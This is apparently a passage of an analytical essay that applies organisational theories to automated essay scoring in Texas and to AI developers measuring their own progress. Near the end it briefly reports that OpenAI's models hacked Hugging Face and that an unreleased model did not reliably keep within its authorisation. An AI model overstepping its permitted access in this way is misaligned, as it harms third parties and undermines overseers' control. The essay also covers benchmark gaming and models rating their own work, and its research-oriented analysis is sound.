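Schools first became suspicious of the program because so many pupils scored zero on their essays. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, noted that roughly eight in ten written answers in the autumn 2023 test for English II, a high-school course, scored zero, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when people had marked them all. The agency replied that many pupils who take the autumn test are retaking it after failing.

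That explanation does not explain the results in Dallas, where the share of fifth-graders who scored zero on the essay rose from 25% to 49% in a year. The superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, told WFAA, a local television station, that the only other change was the computer scoring.

The evaluation gives some reason to doubt that the program was to blame. In that spring's statewide random sample, human readers gave fifth-grade essays an average of 1.73 points out of six for ideas, and the program gave the same essays 1.75. The human readers may have been stricter than the markers of the year before, the question may have been harder, or Dallas may have differed from the rest of the state.

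### What the re-marks show

A district that doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. The district pays $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. The agency never lowers a score on review.

KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a Texas Tribune article, reports that requests rose from 2,758 for spring 2024 to 21,620 the next year and 64,489 in spring 2026. The table combines these figures with those in Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) and KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026).

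| District and year | Tests sent for re-marking | Share that came back higher |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | more than 4,600 | 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | 37% |
| Dallas, 2026 | more than 5,100 | 34% |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, 2026 | 597 | 24% |
| All Texas, 2025 (by late July) | about 21,600 | 28% |
| All Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | about 21% |

Ordinary disagreement between markers could produce many of these rates. If a second marker gives a different total for half of all essays, and is as likely to go up as down, a quarter of re-marks will come back higher. Another quarter would come back lower if the agency allowed it. Disagreement was about this common in spring 2024, when the program and the human readers gave the same total for ideas on 49% to 59% of essays. Districts also choose essays they think deserve more, which should raise the rate further.

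Disagreement of this kind is a poor explanation for the third-grade results in 2025. Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts sent in gained points. If second markers were as likely to lower a score as to raise it, no more than half should have risen, unless districts were remarkably good at picking under-marked essays. Something probably went wrong with the marking of that question.

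The program may not be the only source of error, because people make mistakes too. Of the more than 13,300 reading scores that rose in 2026, people had given 42% of the original marks and the program 58%. People mark only about a quarter of answers at first, so their marks were overrepresented among the corrections. But they also get many of the borderline answers, which are harder to mark. A fair comparison would require knowing how many of the disputed answers people and the program had each marked.

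The appeals court also noted that a re-mark can show that the program and a person disagree, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" An essay near the border between two marks may have no single correct mark, but the result can still matter a great deal to the pupil. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, re-marking raised the scores on 22 of 59 disputed tests and moved seven pupils from failing to passing, which spared some of them a remedial English class.

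### Money and attention move to the borderline

Texas grades its schools and districts from A to F, largely by how many pupils reach certain levels on the tests. If a school fails for several years, the state education commissioner can replace the district's elected board. Districts therefore have good reason to care about pupils who narrowly miss a level.

Northside, a large district in San Antonio, told KSAT that it used "internal modeling" to identify campuses for re-marking requests. It sent in 60 tests from one campus, and three reached a higher level. The neighbouring North East district examined its scores and requested no re-marks because it decided that re-marking would not help its scores or ratings. Neither district said it had looked for the essays with the least accurate marks.

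Since December 2025, the agency has automatically had people re-mark an essay when the pupil is one point short of the next level. In Northside this affected 23% of reading tests in grades three to eight. An official from another district told the Tribune that the district could now use its own money to request re-marking for pupils who were two points short. A pupil in the middle of a level, whose essay might be just as badly marked, is less likely to have it re-marked.

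All this supports Espeland and Sauder's prediction. If about 51,000 of the requests in 2026 left the score unchanged, districts would pay roughly $2.5 million in fees, about a quarter of what the state agency said it saved by using the program. Dallas gives a less calculating reason for its requests, saying that pupils benefit when people read their work. A district could make these requests both to help its pupils and to improve its rating.

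Schools' preoccupation with borderline pupils predates machine marking. In 2005, the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings described a Texas elementary school where teachers concentrated on "bubble kids", pupils who were close to passing the state reading test, at the expense of those further below. Schools already had a reason to do this because of performance levels and school ratings, and uncertainty about machine marking has added another way to act on it.

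The same requests partly support Meyer and Rowan's prediction. Dallas estimated that re-marks, including the automatic ones, raised the ratings of five campuses in 2026. In Arlington, 38 campuses received higher scores in December 2025, which in some cases raised a school's overall rating by a letter. None of these changes required anyone to teach differently. However, correcting an unfairly low mark is not gaming, because the better rating may be the accurate one. Requesting re-marks would become gaming if districts kept challenging fair marks in the hope of getting a more generous reader, and the rule against lowering scores encourages this.

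Meyer and Rowan thought schools could decouple teaching from formal requirements because outsiders rarely inspected lessons, but an annual test with an essay in every grade is a kind of inspection. The writing that teachers now assign would show whether they have carried on as before.

### Writing for the machine

Other scoring programs have given high scores to bad essays. In 2001, researchers at Educational Testing Service invited writers to try to fool its program, e-rater. The most successful wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later worked with students on a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. A commercial scoring product gave one of its essays 5.4 out of 6.

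These writers set out to expose a weakness, but pupils have also found weaknesses. A Utah official told NPR in 2018 that a pupil there had received a good score for a page filled with the letter "b", and that others had copied one good paragraph several times.

The Texas program has checks against the simplest tricks. It gives zero to an essay made up mainly of repeated text, and sends essays with unfamiliar vocabulary to a person. Annual retraining should also help, because it uses human marks for some of that year's essays. Gao and colleagues considered a similar remedy for reward models. But the 2024 evaluation tests the program on pupils' ordinary essays and has no section on essays written to exploit its weaknesses. A pupil who pads an essay with long words might not trigger any of the checks.

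Winner's prediction depends more on whether teachers have changed their idea of good writing. An educator named Pilgrim predicted in KERA News (2024) that teachers would develop a formula for pupils to follow, especially because of machine scoring. But such formulas existed before the program. In a common one, RACE, pupils restate the question, answer it, cite the text and explain.

There is some direct evidence that teachers use machines to prepare pupils for the test. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told the Chronicle that she thought she had used AI to score one set of practice essays, and that she had told pupils "this is who's going to be your evaluator". Region 7 ESC, a regional centre that supports school districts, has an AI tool called *WriteAlign ECR Grader* that scores practice essays against the state's marking guide. If teachers use such tools often, pupils could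 adjust their writing to a machine many times before the test. How much this would help depends on how closely the tool's marks resemble those of the state's program.

Yet Walker also made her pupils write a long research paper by hand, and she prefers an unpolished essay to one written by AI. Like the teachers in Winner's College Board example, she has prepared her pupils for the scoring program without adopting its standard as her own.

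In *Writing Instruction*, terryu, a critic of the Texas tests, argues that the test questions reflect an old-fashioned view of composition that makes room for automated scoring. The agency gave KERA a different reason for the questions. It considers them fairer because pupils can answer from the passage alone, without drawing on their own experiences. Questions designed for fairness may happen to suit a machine, so one cannot tell from the questions alone whether fairness or automated scoring was considered first.

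The strongest evidence against Winner comes from the Spanish versions of the tests. The program does not score them, and the agency has people mark every written answer. If the agency had adapted its aims to the machine, it might have dropped written answers in Spanish or replaced them with multiple-choice questions. Instead, it kept them and paid for human marking. The evidence so far contradicts Winner's prediction at the level of state policy, but the prediction remains untested in classrooms.

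The Spanish tests could also provide the missing evidence. Researchers could compare how teachers in the same schools prepare pupils for the Spanish and English essays, and how this changed after December 2023. If formulas spread only in English lessons, the program would be a likely cause. If they spread equally in both, the test itself would be a better explanation. If neither changed, that would favour Meyer and Rowan.

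### Who decides whether the program works

Michels observed that party members came to depend on their leaders for information. Texas districts were in a similar position in August 2024, when five of them sued the commissioner, Mike Morath, to stop him from publishing that year's school ratings. Another 28 joined the suit. The districts argued, among other things, that the automated marks were unreliable.

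A trial court blocked the ratings, but the appeals court reversed that decision on 3 July 2025. The state had called as witnesses several members of the expert committee that advises it on testing. One of them, the Harvard professor Andrew Ho, attributed the poor results to a real decline in achievement. The districts called no testing experts, but they did call school administrators who found the results hard to explain. The court held that the administrators' doubts were not evidence against the program.

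The commissioner appoints the expert committee, and Cambium, which built the program, also reported on its performance. The districts had asked for the agency's figures on re-marking and essay scores, and some of the records they wanted had to come from the company that developed the tests. A dissenting judge would have let them seek more evidence, which the majority compared to fishing in a pond of millions of answers. Districts that wanted to show a fault in the program therefore needed data they did not control, as Michels would have expected, although nothing prevented them from hiring their own expert.

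The agency has also defended the program when districts complained. After Alpine's superintendent questioned her results, an official replied that the discrepancies came from "the inherent variability in evaluating writing" and not from automated scoring. This answer is reasonable for Alpine, where scores rose on 37% of disputed tests, but it would be much less convincing for the third-grade essays in Dallas. Region 13 ESC's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from another regional support centre, also maintains that the zeros were correct because pupils had written off-topic or not answered the question.

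But people also defend systems that work, so confirming Michels's prediction would require evidence that the agency protected the program at the expense of accurate marks. Some of its decisions suggest otherwise. From spring 2026, the Texas Education Agency (2025) let districts download their pupils' written answers, which makes its marks easier to challenge. According to *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, a new law requires automatic re-marking by hand only from 2027–28, but the agency started almost two years early.

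It is also doubtful that the program shifted power. The agency already ran the marking when people did all of it, and the commissioner's authority over schools comes from the Legislature, which can also end the program. In March 2025, *H.B. No. 5282* (Hinojosa, 2025) proposed banning AI from scoring written answers, and another bill would have given parents of failing pupils a free re-mark by hand. The state was still using the program a year later. There is some support for Michels's prediction that the scorers would defend the scoring, but none for his prediction that power would pass to them.

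### Bail judges and the fear of blame

Texas is a poor place to test whether officials protect themselves by deferring to scores. Human markers cannot defer to the program because they do not see its marks. A principal can see them, but accepting a low mark may damage her career, so Merton would expect her to dispute it.

The economist Alex Albright studied a better case in her working paper *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Judges in Kentucky decide whether a defendant awaiting trial must pay money bail. Releasing someone who then commits a violent crime can ruin a judge's reputation, while few people notice when a defendant stays in jail unnecessarily. In 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail for defendants whose risk scores fell below a cut-off.

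Albright compared how decisions changed in cases on either side of the cut-off, where defendants had similar scores but only some came with a lenient recommendation. The recommendation increased lenient decisions in these cases by 40%. Because the scores were so similar, new information about the defendants probably doesn't explain the increase, although the label "moderate risk" may have had some influence. Albright concluded that the results were consistent with the recommendation protecting judges from blame, because a judge could say she had followed the official advice if a release went wrong.

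This supports Merton's prediction, though these judges unexpectedly became more generous once somebody else shared the blame. The officials Merton described used rules to refuse people.

Even with this protection, judges did not always follow the score. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky's law increased releases only slightly overall, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. In an earlier paper, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The bail results also do not show that judges came to value the score for its own sake.

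### Has cheap marking made the tests better?

The more hopeful prediction about AI fits the Texas case best on the breadth of the tests. In Winner's example, computer scoring narrowed the College Board's tests, but in Texas it helped the state broaden its own. The Legislature wanted fewer multiple-choice questions, and the scoring program made the additional written answers affordable. This was close to the straight-line picture of tool use that Winner thought was rare, although the agency was already interested in the tool and had recommended further study of automated scoring in its report on a trial of alternative writing tests (Texas Education Agency, 2018).

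Checking is a weaker point. Human markers check a random tenth of answers every year, which is more than many organizations do with their measures. The state also reviews answers that the program does not mark. The Texas Tribune reported that in September 2026 experts reconsidered short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, and about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams gained points. But all these checks concern marks on the same test. Schools have no second, independent measure of writing to compare with it, as business schools have several rankings. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, worries that even the existing checks may not last, and told the Chronicle that "people stop checking."

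Frequently changing a measure makes it harder to game, but also harder to meet honestly and to compare from one year to the next. The districts that sued in 2024 also complained that the commissioner had raised the standard for an A too late in the year for schools to respond. The court ruled that he could change standards at any time during the school year.

In September 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 8, which replaces the annual STAAR with three shorter tests a year from autumn 2027 (Community Impact, 2025). The bill's author presented this as a way to end the stress of a single high-stakes day, not as a way to save money on marking. According to Region 4 ESC's *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026), schools will receive results within two business days, and the state will continue to re-mark some written answers automatically. Pupils will take the writing part of the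 final test in the first half of April, which may give human markers more time. If it does not, the state will have to choose between quick results and the human marks it needs to check and retrain the marking program.

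## AI developers that measure their work with their own models

AI developers are in a more awkward position than the Texas Education Agency because they make the models, use them to do more and more of the work, and can also use them to judge how the work is going. Anthropic did all three in September 2026, when it published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's research and development its Claude models perform.

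Outsiders would struggle to produce such a figure. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks show what models can do but not how much they speed up the development of new ones. That evidence has to come from inside the companies, and *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes their disclosures so far as "patchy, voluntary releases".

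### How Claude rates Claude

The index uses a scale created by Epoch AI, a research organization, that runs from AL0 (AI takes no part) to AL5 (AI works with no human involved). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that a model at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

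According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model then assigned it a level on the AL scale. By this method, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5.

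The index counts tasks that cross a line, so its rise of at least twenty-six-fold in six months does not mean that Claude's independence grew by the same factor. Suppose that Claude's independence varies between tasks along a bell curve. Moving the whole curve by about 1.7 standard deviations would raise the share above the line from 1% to 26%, and another move of the same size would raise it to about 85%. The figure can therefore jump even if Claude's independence grows at a steady rate. It also depends on where the judge draws the line. Roughly two-thirds of the work sits at AL3, so drawing the line between "close direction" and "supervision" slightly lower could raise the figure a great deal.

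Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic called the index a prototype and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. Researchers have found that language models grading texts tend to favour their own writing, but this does not show that they exaggerate their own independence, and Claude's ratings could overstate or understate it. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index, with third parties to validate it. Outside engineers could provide a simple check by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, much as the human markers in Texas do.

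It isn't obvious which way Anthropic would want the figure to err. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a model that helps to build its successor might impress investors. A high figure also supports the case for regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down five days earlier. As far as outsiders know, nobody at Anthropic loses a job or a bonus over the index, so it is under less pressure than the English waiting-time figures were.

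Ridgway's point about measures without rewards may matter more. Anthropic plans to publish the figure regularly, and its staff could start to see handing a task to Claude as an achievement in itself, even when a person would have done the task better. That would be goal displacement, and Anthropic could not detect it from the index, because every such task would raise the score.

### An outside estimate, with most of the evidence removed

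METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, has done the most thorough outside check so far, though it examined how fast Anthropic's models are improving, not the 26%. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

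The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

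Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, people using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

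METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public in much the same position as the Texas school districts.

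METR saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator.

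A figure just on the convenient side of a round number recalls the ambulances that arrived in just under eight minutes. However, the ambulance data covered thousands of journeys, while this is a single estimate, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. The wording still mattered, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

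### A target of twice as many pull requests

As far as outsiders know, Anthropic has not made any of these figures a target for its staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer-support software company that did set a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose to measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product.

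The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The increase came mostly when each developer started using AI tools, and it grew as they used them more. Little of it came at the time of the announcement.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as in the study of English and Scottish waiting times. The comparison group was developers whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. The main estimate was an increase of 1.46 times, well short of double. Some other methods gave smaller effects, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

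The developers apparently didn't raise their count of merged pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They also didn't pad the count with routine maintenance, since new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Pressure alone should have raised output soon after the announcement, among both users and non-users of AI, but that isn't what happened. He and colleagues regard these checks as evidence against gaming, but not as evidence that the extra code was worth having.

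Human review, which the target did not count, declined. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, so AI was both writing and checking most of them.

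This is similar to what happened at the English eye department, except that nobody has yet found any harm. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise. But developers reverse a change when someone quickly notices a fault, and He and colleagues could not rule out faults that take longer to appear.

Other programmers describe the same pressure. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Anthropic found that human review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

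None of this shows that the software company's goals had changed. Its managers may have sensibly decided that a person no longer needed to read every change. Their reaction to the cost would be a better clue. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Managers who wanted productivity would ask what the additional changes had earned, while managers who had come to value the count for its own sake would be satisfied that it had doubled.

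In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The gap between coding and releases can arise even if programmers haven't lost sight of the product. If writing code is a third of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the whole job goes only about 27% faster, because testing, design and deciding what to build take as long as before. This doesn't explain why downloads didn't rise correspondingly. People may have only so much use for new software, or the additional releases may not be very good.

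The study shows that coding activity has become a worse guide to useful output. This could happen even if nobody had made activity a target, so it is not necessarily an example of Goodhart's law. To find out whether goals had been displaced, a researcher would need to show managers the figures for releases and downloads and see whether the managers kept rewarding activity.

### Choosing which score to publish

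AI developers also compete on tests that outsiders run. Visitors to the website Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked best. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

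Choosing the highest-rated version raises the same problem as picking the best of a hundred answers. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated version would then appear about 20 points better than it was. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 22 points separated the top four companies in March 2026, so an error of this size could change their order. In practice some versions are better than others, so choosing the highest-rated one partly selects for quality. Rating the chosen version again with fresh votes would remove most of the error. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

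Besides choosing a lucky score, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, while people who downloaded the model got a different version. This gaming suggests that Meta wanted the publicity of a high rating, not that anybody there thought a high rating was what made a model good.

OpenAI's treatment of SWE-bench Verified is evidence that a developer can give up a measure, even one it helped to create. The benchmark asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, and OpenAI selected its 500 problems in 2024 with the help of human programmers. In February 2026 the company published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended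 a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it also dropped later that year after another audit.

The officials Merton described would have defended a procedure they had worked on for so long. OpenAI did not, and a sceptic could say this was because it had little left to gain from a benchmark that models had mostly solved, and because the faulty tests had been holding its scores down. But that does not explain very well why the company also published the finding that models had seen the problems before, which cast doubt on the high scores it had advertised.

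Benchmarks may also disappear too quickly for people to become attached to them. Stanford HAI notes that models now take only months to saturate tests that their designers expected to last for years, whereas an official might apply the same residence rule for a whole career. People could still become attached to being first on whatever benchmark is current. Retiring an old benchmark would not weaken that attachment, so OpenAI's audits are better evidence of its view of two tests than of how it views being first.

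### Safety pledges and the company's survival

Michels predicted that leaders would protect their organization at the expense of its aims. Anthropic is a good case to examine because it has always presented safety as its reason for existing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version under which it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

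The case for displacement is fairly strong. Anthropic argues that it must be among the leading developers to influence how safely the industry behaves, which makes commercial success a means to safety. The pledge mattered only when commercial success and safety conflicted, and the company removed it before it had to choose between them. Its reasoning also resembles that of the German socialists who thought their party too important to risk, and the company can use it to excuse just as many compromises.

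However, the pledge was only a means. Anthropic has argued that if one developer pauses alone, another will just take the lead. If so, the company would have lost influence by keeping the pledge without making anyone safer, and Merton would have recognized this as following a rule after it has stopped serving its purpose. Anthropic also made the change openly, though NASA's search for a new mission showed that openness does not settle the question.

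The two readings differ on what Anthropic should do when its competitors are willing to slow down too. If competition was the only obstacle, Anthropic should then slow down. Amodei called for a general slowdown on 12 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump did not. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

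Most of the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic came before Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, because METR's comparison begins in October 2025. Headlines in November nevertheless contrasted his call with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. More relevantly, Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October. The company had not stopped, although nobody had yet agreed to the coordinated slowdown he had asked for.

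OpenAI's conduct in the same months seems to fit Michels's theory less well. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. In late September it paused more of the work on its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Each decision gave competitors time to catch up, and a company that put its own position first would have been reluctant to make any of them.

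Michels could have explained OpenAI's pause as self-protection. He expected leaders to be cautious, and a company whose agents have broken into another firm has good reason to fear lawsuits, regulators and the loss of customers. But if racing ahead and pausing both count as evidence that a company puts its survival first, the theory has the same weakness as Michels's explanation of the Ruhr miners' strike.

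Decisions where safety and the company's interests clearly diverge would be more informative. The pauses in training are poor examples because they followed incidents that had already embarrassed OpenAI. The shelved release is a better example because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, and outsiders might not have learned of it for some time. Even so, releasing a model that exceeds its authority could have caused another embarrassing incident within weeks.

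A clearer case may come from Anthropic. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who believes Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If Anthropic agrees and accepts any burdensome safeguards that follow, that would count against Michels's account. If it moves the threshold instead, his account would look stronger, unless the company can show that the old threshold was faulty, as OpenAI did with its benchmark.
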